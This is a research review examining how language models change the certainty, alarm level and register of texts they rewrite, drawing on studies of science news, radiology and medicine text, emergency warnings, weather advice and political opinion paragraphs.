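Here n is the number of words or word fragments in the rewrite. A word lowers the score only if it is improbable under all three instructions, so the measure would miss changes in meaning that the conventions of a register make likely. For example, if the model has learned that safety notices often include "immediately", p_style will be high, and an unwarranted "immediately" will be counted as preserved content.

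### A rule for licensed changes

A workable rule is that a rewrite may change the source's form but must keep its commitments, unless the brief names them or clearly allows them to change. To apply the rule, an assessor lists the commitments in the source, marks those that differ in the rewrite, and only then checks each difference against the brief. Following this order makes the assessor less likely to overlook a change because it sounds natural in the genre.

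When a user asks for a rewrite in a particular genre, such as a news story, the model may add a headline, reorder the information and use an impersonal tone, but it should not change how certain a finding is. If the user asks for the text to sound urgent, the model may tell readers to act today, but it still should not tell them that a minor fault is deadly.

Under this rule, a rewrite can change the words but must keep the writer's commitment. An engineer who writes "You might want to look at this" to a close colleague may be asking for prompt action, and a public notice would have to say so more directly. Nida's concern with readers' responses is useful here because the same words can carry different force in different registers. But the rewriter needs some reason to think the colleague would have understood the sentence as urgent.

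Under this strict rule, some changes count as errors even though users would have welcomed them, since writers tolerate some distortion of their meaning. A fundraiser who asks for a more persuasive letter may be delighted when "could help 300 families" becomes "will help 300 families". But the donors never see the fundraiser's instructions, so they will believe the promise.

A change that the brief allows can still be dishonest. If a user tells the model to present a tentative finding as established and it does, it has followed the brief, but by Nord's standard the result betrays the readers. The rule separates changes the user requested from changes the model made on its own, but it doesn't determine whether the request was defensible.

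### Hard cases

Some warning labels use "danger", "warning" and "caution" as grades of severity, so the choice of heading is a claim about how severe the hazard is. A model asked to write such a label can add a heading, but it has to base the grade on the source. If the source doesn't indicate how bad an injury could be, the model can ask the user or choose an ungraded heading such as "Safety information". If the user specifically asks for "DANGER", the user has chosen the grade, but the text underneath should still describe the hazard as the source does.

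Plain-language versions are also difficult, because they have to leave things out. A made-up radiology report might read, "4 mm nodule in the right upper lobe, probably benign. Repeat CT in 12 months."

| Plain-language wording | What is lost | Licensed? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a spot on your right lung." | Size and exact position | Yes |
| "It is probably harmless." | Nothing important | Yes |
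| "It is harmless." | The uncertainty | No |
| "You need another scan in a year." | The type of scan | Yes, if the clinic arranges it |
| "You need another scan." | The date | No |

Leaving out a detail usually makes a statement weaker, so the source still supports it. For example, "a 4 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" supports "a spot on the right lung". Leaving out a hedge or a condition makes the statement stronger, and "probably benign" does not support "harmless". Checking whether the source supports the rewrite catches many bad omissions, but "You need another scan" would pass even though it leaves out the date. The assessor also has to check whether readers can still follow the source's instructions.

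A tight word limit may make it impossible to pass both tests. If there is no room for "It is probably harmless", the model could drop the whole sentence rather than only the word "probably". Every remaining statement would be true, but the patient would learn of a spot on the lung and a second scan with no reassurance, and the report would be much more frightening than the radiologist's. In that case the model should tell the user that the limit is too short.

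## Do models make claims more certain when the genre favours confidence?

Several models do, but not all, and models also strengthen claims when nobody has asked for a new genre. In the closest thing to a direct test, Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite the same scientific findings as paraphrases and as news. The news versions changed the certainty of the findings more often than the paraphrases did, and most of the additional changes made the findings sound more certain. The evidence from medicine and academic writing is more mixed, and suggests that the purpose stated in the prompt can matter as much as the genre.

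### Science news written by people

Science news often overstated research well before people used chatbots to write it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, studied 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the scientific papers behind them and with the 668 resulting news stories.

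Many of the papers reported only correlations, so the researchers graded the strength of the causal claims in each text. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" gets a low grade, "might increase cancer risk" a higher one and "increases cancer risk" the highest. The scale combines certainty with the type of relationship claimed, since "might" expresses a degree of certainty, while "associated with" describes a different relationship from "increases".

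In 39% of the news stories about such papers, the main claim was stronger than in the paper. Most of this exaggeration was already in the press release. When a press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the stories based on it did too, compared with 18% when it did not. A journalist can therefore follow the conventions of news writing without strengthening the paper's claim.

Exaggeration did not clearly get the universities more news coverage either. Of the press releases with overstated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overstated causal claims also became less common in press releases after researchers drew attention to the problem, according to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020).

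### How to measure a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty between a source and its rewrite as

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

where c is the degree of certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It splits into the share in which certainty went up and the share in which it went down.

Nobody can read c directly off a text, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a judge. They gave it both texts, labelled A and B, without revealing which was the source. The judge rated which text presented the main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

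Model judges sometimes favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. If the two answers were opposite, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. This happened with 7% to 13% of the paraphrases of scientific findings and 10% to 18% of the news versions, depending on the model that wrote the text.

To check the judge, 129 people each rated 20 pairs from a subset of 240. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one ordinary reader.

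The researchers also tested the judge on pairs they had constructed, using an earlier version of its prompt. It identified 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it found a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, rating the new version stronger in nine and weaker in four. People disagreed about pairs of this kind too, so some may really have differed in certainty. Still, part of any reported distortion rate is probably noise, and a difference of two or three percentage points between models is weak evidence that one distorts more than the other.

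### The same findings as paraphrases and as news

The main experiment used 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers. The prompt for the news version was to imagine being a *New York Times* journalist and write one sentence suitable for publication. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source's in either direction.

| Model | Paraphrase | News |
|---|---|---|
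| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Average | 50.6 | 64.3 |

All five models distorted certainty more often when writing news than when paraphrasing. On average, the share of findings that became more certain rose from 26.7% for paraphrases to 39.7% for news, while the share that became less certain barely changed (23.9% to 24.6%). This is the best evidence so far for the register hypothesis, because the sources were the same and the additional changes went in the direction the genre favours.

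The paraphrase prompt also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, but the news prompt did not. This difference may hide part of the effect, because a model writing news could keep a careful phrase word for word. Even so, distortion was higher in the news versions.

One source sentence said "These studies provide evidence that" growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence" in its news version. Claude Haiku wrote "Scientists have discovered", a common opening in science journalism that presents the finding as certain. Beyond this example, Belem and colleagues noticed that Claude and Gemini adopted journalistic phrases and stronger verbs, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source paper's voice and distorted less.

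The models strengthened hedged findings most often. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain quarter of the sources, but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Some of this is unavoidable, since a text that is already certain has little room to become more so. But if that were the only reason, strengthening in the first group should have been about as common as weakening in the second. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the most certain findings, for example by changing "show" to "demonstrate".

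Most of the changes were slight. If we count only the news versions that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, the rates fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still made more findings clearly stronger than clearly weaker.

The direction of the effect also depends partly on how one measures it. Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older kind of classifier, which learned from human ratings and scores each text separately. They again found more distortion in news than in paraphrases for all five models, with averages of 36% and 30%. But only about two points of the difference came from findings that became more certain, while about four came from findings that became less certain. This classifier is bad at detecting increases in certainty in texts that already sound fairly sure, so it may have missed many such increases. Still, we can be more confident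 that the news prompt increased distortion than that it mainly increased certainty.

### Comparison with human journalists

The dataset also contained sentences from real news stories about the same findings. The model judge rated 23.9% of these as differing in certainty from the paper, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that models change certainty more often than journalists do.

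Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists may have had more context and different editorial aims, and they did not write under the same instructions as the models. The researchers also kept only news sentences that human raters had matched closely to the scientific finding, which could exclude the freest human rewrites. The 23.9% includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how often the journalists made a finding sound more certain. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

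### Checks on other explanations

Length differences do not fully explain the effect of the news prompt. Even in news versions within one word of the source's length, several models strengthened about half of the findings. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice raised distortion by 9% to 20% across the paraphrases and news versions, mostly by increasing certainty.

Larger models still had the problem, and their results make its direction harder to describe. The table shows the results for news, with the decreases calculated from the other two columns.

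| Model | Any change (%) | More certain (%) | Less certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, although the brief asked for a genre that favours confidence. The researchers did not have it paraphrase the same findings, so the news prompt may still have made it somewhat more confident than it would otherwise have been. But these results don't show that models in general make science news too certain, since Claude and Gemini did so while GPT-5.4 tended to do the opposite.

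### Medical text

Simplifying text for patients should also test the hypothesis, since plain language favours short, direct statements. Belem and colleagues had the same five models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports and also simplify them for patients. Four of the five distorted certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing. For example, Qwen3 8B's rate fell from 31.1% to 18.2%. Gemini's rose slightly, from 24.3% to 26.8%.

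This looks like evidence against the hypothesis, but the prompts make it hard to interpret. The simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and not to add interpretations, while the paraphrase prompt did not. Those instructions may have kept the models from removing hedges, regardless of the register's effect.

Paraphrasing can also remove doubt gradually, even without a change of register. When models repeatedly paraphrased their own versions of radiology sentences, the share that were more certain than the original kept growing. For Claude Haiku, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". With scientific findings, most of the distortion happened in the first rewrite. The difference may arise because radiology sentences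 contain about three times as many hedges, which leaves more for later rewrites to weaken, but the researchers have not shown this.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) studied 1,200 texts, which were either whole sections of clinical documents or complete pathology reports. They identified 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" signals how certain a diagnosis or finding is, and sorted them into five levels of certainty. Three models then wrote a summary of each text for another clinician and a plain-language revision for the patient. A "baseline" prompt gave only the task, while a "guarded" prompt also told the model to add no diagnoses and to keep hedged statements hedged.

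| Task and prompt | Kept the same level (%) | Became a definite statement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, baseline | 43.3–45.6 | 37.9–41.9 |
| Clinician summary, guarded | 56.2–62.5 | 23.6–29.3 |
| Patient revision, baseline | 33.6–39.0 | 42.7–45.0 |
| Patient revision, guarded | 43.4–47.7 | 34.4–40.1 |

These figures cover only the diagnoses and findings that a model still mentioned. Under the baseline prompt, the models left out between 45% and 67% of the diagnoses and findings in the source. The models expressed more doubt than the source in only about 1% to 2% of cases.

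The patient versions preserved certainty less well than the clinician summaries under both prompts. Du and colleagues suggest that clinicians expect hedged language, while a model writing for patients tends to simplify away the nuances. That would fit the register hypothesis, especially since one might expect a summary to lose more hedges than a revision. But the models were summarising for clinicians and revising for patients, so the task changed as well as the audience.

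The rates need some caution. More than a third of the annotated phrases are definite negatives, such as "no fracture", which express no doubt that a rewrite could lose. Rules found the phrases by matching a list of 91 mostly clinical expressions, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. If a patient version expresses doubt in everyday words not on the list, the benchmark could record the doubt as lost.

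The models may be able to recognise distinctions they fail to preserve. Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify individual phrases by level, and it was right 78% of the time. It did worst on "possible", which it had trouble separating from the neighbouring levels.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every "may" and still claim more than its source, by dropping the conditions under which a finding holds. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by 10 models. They counted a summary as broader if it did any of the following where the source had not:

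- made a statement about a whole category of people or things, without saying how many
- put a result in the present tense, as if it held generally
- turned a result into a recommendation

In one of the studies, a specified weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

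Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the prompt asked only for a summary, the number rose to 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two newer Claude models produced 31 and 40, neither significantly different from the abstracts. The researchers collected the last summaries in March 2025, so all of the models are now old.

Some of these changes are more serious than others. If a trial found that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, a summary that says it "does not" increase them counts as broader, though many readers would consider the present tense normal in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the source had drawn the broader conclusions, not whether those conclusions were justified.

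Statements about whole categories are a greater concern because readers can take them in different ways. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" might refer to some patients, most patients or all of them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'. The specialists knew who their readers were, whereas the prompts gave the models no audience or genre. The experiment therefore shows that models can overstate findings even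 when they aren't asked to write in a confident genre. It provides little evidence about how models compare with press officers or journalists, who may have more reason to exaggerate.

Two studies appear to conflict on the effect of randomness. With models set to be as predictable as possible, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower, whereas Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion increased. One study measured how broad claims were and the other how certain they were, and they tested different models, so neither justifies a general rule about which setting is safer.

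### Academic prose, where hedging is normal

Models can make claims more certain even when asked to write in an academic register, where hedging is the norm. Belem and colleagues had the five models paraphrase and summarise 500 research abstracts, with an instruction to preserve the academic tone. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The exact rates are tentative because the judge first had to match up the claims in each pair of texts, and nobody has checked this longer procedure against human ratings.

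Published papers show a similar trend. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts on machine learning and language technology after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Stock phrases such as "extensive experiments across" became much more common. The drop in hedges is consistent with authors using models that remove them, but the counts don't show which abstracts a model had edited, and authors may have changed their own writing habits.

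More recent models can also weaken academic claims. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked them to revise each to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that they did not hold or that the evidence did not establish them. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

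Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated. But a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the qualifications the model added.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues varied the prompt for five GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt asked only for polishing, even of a paper meant for a leading conference, the models softened 3% to 11% of the claims. When it mentioned peer review or a reviewer's likely concerns, they softened 14% to 33%. Register can't explain the difference, because both sets of paragraphs were academic prose for the same kind of conference, so the models were responding to the stated purpose of surviving criticism.

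This also makes the news experiment harder to interpret. The prompt "Imagine you are a *New York Times* journalist" specifies a register but also suggests a purpose, such as attracting readers. A model might state a finding more strongly to serve that purpose rather than because science news usually sounds confident.

### Asking the model to be careful

Asking models in general terms to be accurate has had unpredictable effects. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek's summaries with such a conclusion rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. In Liao and colleagues' tests, asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph narrowed claims instead. GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications in response to that request as it did when asked to satisfy peer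 reviewers.

Explicitly telling the model to preserve certainty seems to work better. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions to their prompts: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The gap between the two tasks shrank from almost 14 points to less than 2, even though the prompt still asked for a sentence fit for the *New York Times*. Most of the extra distortion in news was therefore avoidable, as one would expect given the human journalists who kept cautious findings cautious.

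The instruction about certainty also roughly balanced increases and decreases, which the other two had not done. But about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source in certainty. A publisher that looked only at the average would see almost no bias, even though many of its readers would get a finding that sounded firmer or weaker than the one in the paper.

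## Do models add alarm to warnings?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether emergency alerts, medicine leaflets, product recalls, security advisories or weather warnings become more alarming when a model rewrites them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from models that wrote warnings from scratch, picked words to describe a risk, or rewrote other kinds of emotional text.

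According to *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems*, several working early-warning systems already use language models to help translate alerts.

The closest studies on medicines don't measure alarm. Researchers who had models simplify drug-safety notices scored readability and accuracy. *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* tested GPT-4 on British guidelines for injectable medicines and found that most of the unintended changes were omissions. *Beyond GPT-4* gives the counts. At least one pharmacist found an omission in 30 of the 153 subsections, a change of meaning in 18 and an addition in 7. These counts don't separate omissions that make a guideline milder, by removing a side effect, from those that make it more alarming, by removing the condition under which the side effect occurs. *PlainPairs* (2026), a collection that pairs the prescriber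 and patient texts of US medicine labels, could at least show how people handle severity when they write for patients.

### Why alarm can be a matter of fact

A more alarming word sometimes changes only the tone, but in many warnings it changes the factual meaning. For example, the American standards for safety signs and labels, ANSI Z535, give four headings fixed meanings.

| Heading | Meaning |
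|---|---|
| DANGER | The hazard will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it |
| WARNING | The hazard could cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it |
| CAUTION | The hazard could cause minor or moderate injury if people don't avoid it |
| NOTICE | The information is important but doesn't concern injury; it may concern damage to property |

In the pump example, the source mentions no injury. If a leak would only damage the pump, the correct heading under this standard is NOTICE. "WARNING" means that a leaking seal could kill or seriously injure someone.

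Emergency services also treat the level of alarm in a warning as information. The Common Alerting Protocol is an international format for sending the same alert through many channels, such as phones, broadcasters and sirens. It has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty.

| Field | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | How soon should people act? | Immediate, Expected, Future, Past, Unknown |
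| Severity | How great is the threat to life or property? | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| Certainty | How sure is the sender about the event? | Observed, Likely, Possible, Unlikely, Unknown |

The value "Expected" means that people should act within the next hour, and "Likely" means that the chance of the event is greater than about 50%.

It is easier to identify what a rewrite has changed when an alert records severity and certainty in separate fields. Suppose a tsunami alert lists the severity as "Extreme" and the certainty as "Possible". The rewrite "A devastating tsunami will strike the coast" keeps the severity but raises the certainty. Rewriting the alert as "Some high waves are possible" lowers only the severity.

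Some alert levels also stand for an instruction. In testimony about warning messages, Sutton (2025) describes a scale for wildfires and floods on which level 1 means "be aware", level 2 "prepare to evacuate" and level 3 "evacuate". A model that raised level 2 to level 3 could make people leave their homes when they only needed to prepare. Neighbouring areas sometimes use other terms for similar instructions, such as "Ready", "Set" and "Go", so a model could also change the instruction by trying to use more familiar wording.

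### Weather advice and emergency messages

Fadurudeen's test of a weather assistant is the closest evidence on warnings, although it measured advice rather than rewriting. The assistant gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a location's current weather, and the model returned a severity level and a list of things to do. Fadurudeen replayed real situations from October 2026, varying the prompt and whether the model had access to official alerts.

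| Setup | False reassurance during an alert (%) | Any alarm with no alert (%) | Moderate or greater alarm with no alert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alerts, full prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official alerts, neutral prompt | 0 | 87.5 | 3.1 |
| No alert data, neutral prompt | 37.7 | 96.9 | 46.9 |
| No alert data, told to disclose this | 44.9 | 100 | 46.9 |

False reassurance means that the model described conditions as calm, or said there was no immediate threat, while an official alert was in force. Without alert data, the model often made this mistake, but it also raised more false alarms. Because it lacked the information it needed, these errors are weak evidence for or against a consistent tendency toward alarm.

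The row with official alerts and a neutral prompt is more relevant, because the input showed that there was no alert and the model still raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases. In 27 of those, though, the level was "minor", the lowest above "none". False alarms fell from 87.5% to 31.3% when one sentence added to the neutral prompt told the model to say plainly that there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. The false alarms may have occurred because asking a preparedness assistant for advice suggests that the user wants to prepare for something.

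This was a small test of one model, and the data included almost no tornadoes, hurricanes or extreme heat. It is also unclear how much harm false alarms do. Fadurudeen cites a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States suggesting that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

*CrisiText* shows that a model can write calm or alarming emergency messages on request. GPT-4o-mini wrote the good messages with instructions to avoid words that may cause panic, including "dangerous" and "extreme". Two experts reviewed 1,000 of these messages. They found wrong suggestions in 5 and made small edits to 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion".

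For messages with a deliberately bad tone, the researchers asked for a "sensational journalistic style" and panic-inducing words. They had found after several tests that this style worked best for producing text that seems informative but still causes panic. One resulting message, about rain-soaked ground in Washington State, described the region as "in grave danger". This suggests a connection between alarm and genre, but the researchers also asked for panic, so the example doesn't show what the style would have done alone or how a model would write a warning by default.

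Forbidding alarming words could also make a warning too mild. If the source describes extreme flooding, a message without the word "extreme" may understate it. *CrisiText* asked people and a model judge to favour messages that cause less panic, so a calm message could score well on tone even if it understated the hazard.

Other researchers have compared safety messages written by models and by people, with conflicting results. A university team ran emergency-preparedness advertisements of both kinds on Facebook for a campaign in Austin, Texas. According to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?*, the models' messages caused more concern and the human ones made people feel safer, though the article gives no figures. Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may not prepare, so the extra concern may have been useful. But *Comparing AI and human-generated health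 messages in an Arabic cultural context* found "higher sentiment" in models' road-safety messages, which usually means more positive wording. The models in both studies wrote new messages, so they had no source whose severity they could change.

### Choosing words for a risk

Models may also exaggerate how likely a bad outcome is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of predicted probabilities and asked them to choose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". All nine overstated likelihood on average, compared with reference values that draw on expert opinion. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only one percentage point, and its typical error in either direction was 8 points. Seven of the other models, most of them small, had typical errors between 24 and 41 points.

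The predictions were about floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. If models added alarm when the stakes were high, they would have described a 30% chance of a flood in stronger words than a 30% chance of northern lights. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found no systematic effect of the stakes on their calibration score. But this score mainly measures whether a model uses stronger words for higher probabilities within the same setting. A model that described every flood risk one step too strongly could still score well, so the experiment doesn't rule out extra alarm about floods.

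What a model has learned about a subject may matter more than the genre it is writing in. A review, *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, reports that ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model, exaggerated the risks of self-managed medication abortion. *LABEL* (2026) found a bias toward reassurance for medicines more generally. General prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and models' answers follow the same pattern, even though official labels don't. Both findings concern what models have learned. When a model rewrites a leaflet, the facts are in its input, so these biases may be weaker.

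### Political opinions: more confidence, less anger and fear

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from a study of writing about political opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to respond to three political proposals each. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

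Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then received the rating, the list or the full paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The writers could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

| How the writer seemed to readers | Average change with AI, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Confident | +7.8 |
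| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Afraid | −0.7 |

All three models had broadly similar effects, making writers seem more certain but less angry and slightly less afraid. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model that makes science news more confident will also make warnings more frightening. The ratings also describe how afraid the writer seemed, which is different from how afraid the reader felt. An engineer's calm warning that a boiler is about to explode can still frighten the people who read it.

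These averages probably overstate the effect of rewriting, because they include paragraphs that a model drafted from a single number or a list. Across 20 of the ratings, the average change for those paragraphs was about 10 points. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, the change was 6.0 points when asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it.

The effect also depended on the original text. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed much less confident than most gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed very confident gained 2.6. This narrowing resembles levelling out in translations, but here the range also moved upward.

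### Why writers let the changes through

Writers edited the AI paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better. Yet when asked directly how acceptable some of its effects were, on a scale from 0 to 100, writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 on average but seeming more extreme at only 35.0.

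To test whether writers had simply not noticed the changes, Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. They told some of them about effects that people tend to dislike, such as that AI can make their opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the text or preferred the AI version.

A third study tried to fix the problem by giving the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. The increase in apparent extremity fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could be due to chance. Belem and colleagues had more success with a short instruction to preserve certainty, but their models had a complete sentence to work from. The models in the third study had only bullet points, so there was no original paragraph to stay close to.

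Reranking worked better. The researchers used the earlier ratings to train two models, one to predict how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers and the other to predict, from the bullet points, how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The writing model then produced several candidates, and the system chose the one with the smallest difference between the two predictions. This reduced the increase in extremity to 3.4 points, less than half the original increase.

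But after reranking, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Reranking also removed some of the effects they liked, including about a quarter of the gain in confidence and in clarity. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without affecting the others. A company that chose its models by user preference would have little reason to adopt the more faithful version.

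The changes may also influence what readers do. In a game with real money, 802 new readers could send part of 20 pence to the writer of a paragraph, who might send some of it back. They sent about 1.6 pence more when AI had helped the writer. AI paragraphs also persuaded another 7,996 readers more than human ones did, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Persuasion did not differ significantly where AI had changed the impression of the writer only a little.

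Someone who asks for a safety notice and gets a clear, professional one may similarly approve it without noticing that the wording makes the hazard sound more serious. But the participants were writing short political paragraphs for a study, and a safety engineer would presumably read more carefully.

### Models that soften or lose emotion

Models often soften offensive text without being asked. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences that contained slang or slurs, with no instruction about style. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four levels: polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. Taboo sentences moved an average of 1.7 levels toward polite, and derogatory ones moved 0.87. After paraphrasing, 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and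 87.1% of the polite ones were still polite.

The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern, as they do for certainty in science news, but a drop of 1.7 levels is large. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful language. That training wouldn't necessarily soften a warning, because a sentence like "The fumes can kill you" is frightening without being offensive.

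Simplifying a text can weaken its emotion or add emotion. In *Emotion-aware text simplification of user generated content using LLMs*, Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026) asked GPT-4o to make 4,947 Reddit comments easier for people with learning disabilities to read, and to preserve the emotion without softening or exaggerating it. An automatic classifier assigned the same emotion to the original and simplified versions in 72.5% of cases. This figure is a rough estimate, because the classifier was right only 71% of the time on a separate test.

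GPT-4o preserved anger less well than some other emotions. Swear words or sensitive terms appeared in 314 of the original comments but only 31 of the simplified ones, and the model turned one sarcastic complaint about a bad post into praise for a "Great funny post". But it made some neutral comments more negative. It changed "It's how the government treats them" to "The government treats them badly", which adds a judgement the writer hadn't expressed.

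The prompt also told the model to make feelings "clear and simple", which may explain why it sometimes named a feeling the writer had only implied. In a smaller comparison, ChatGPT 5 added an explicit statement of feeling to 58.3% of the posts. For example, after a remark that someone was scary, it added "I feel afraid." A model that simplified a warning this way might turn "Smoke may drift into the area" into "This is frightening", which adds alarm but no useful information.

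### Escalation, softening or genre?

Models don't seem to make everything more alarming. The opinion paragraphs didn't sound angrier or more fearful, and the paraphrased insults lost some of their force. Models don't seem to soften everything either, because the weather assistant found minor hazards on quiet days and GPT-4o added a criticism of the government to a neutral remark.

These results are all compatible with the idea that whether models add or remove alarm depends on genre, but they support it only weakly, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. None of them compared the alarm in a model's rewrites of the same text in two genres, as Belem and colleagues did for certainty. The evidence on science news makes it reasonable to expect genre to affect warnings, but it doesn't indicate how large the effect would be. It may not indicate the direction either,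 since safety notices have conventions for calm, precise instructions as well as for urgent ones.

Several of the results are also consistent with models moving text toward a middle level. The least confident writers gained the most confidence, the most offensive sentences lost the most offensiveness, and quiet weather usually became a "minor" concern. If models do the same to warnings regardless of the genre requested, researchers who test only mild warnings will conclude that models exaggerate hazards, while those who test only severe ones will conclude that models understate them.

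## Do rewrites move toward the requested register or toward one common style?

Rewrites probably do both. When people ask only for a text to be improved or rewritten, several models push it toward the same polished, impersonal prose. When the request specifies a style, that style affects what the model adds and leaves out. But most evidence for a common model style concerns grammar and vocabulary, which can change a great deal without changing what the writer commits to.

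### How to measure a register

The usual method is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber published in 1988. He counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as past-tense verbs, questions and contractions, in texts from 23 registers. He then looked for features that tend to occur together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many personal pronouns and few long words.

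These groups of features gave Biber six dimensions. The first runs from "involved" language, typical of conversation, to "informational" language, typical of official documents. Another separates narrative from non-narrative texts. The dimensions depend on the language being studied. For Czech, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a model with eight dimensions based on 137 features.

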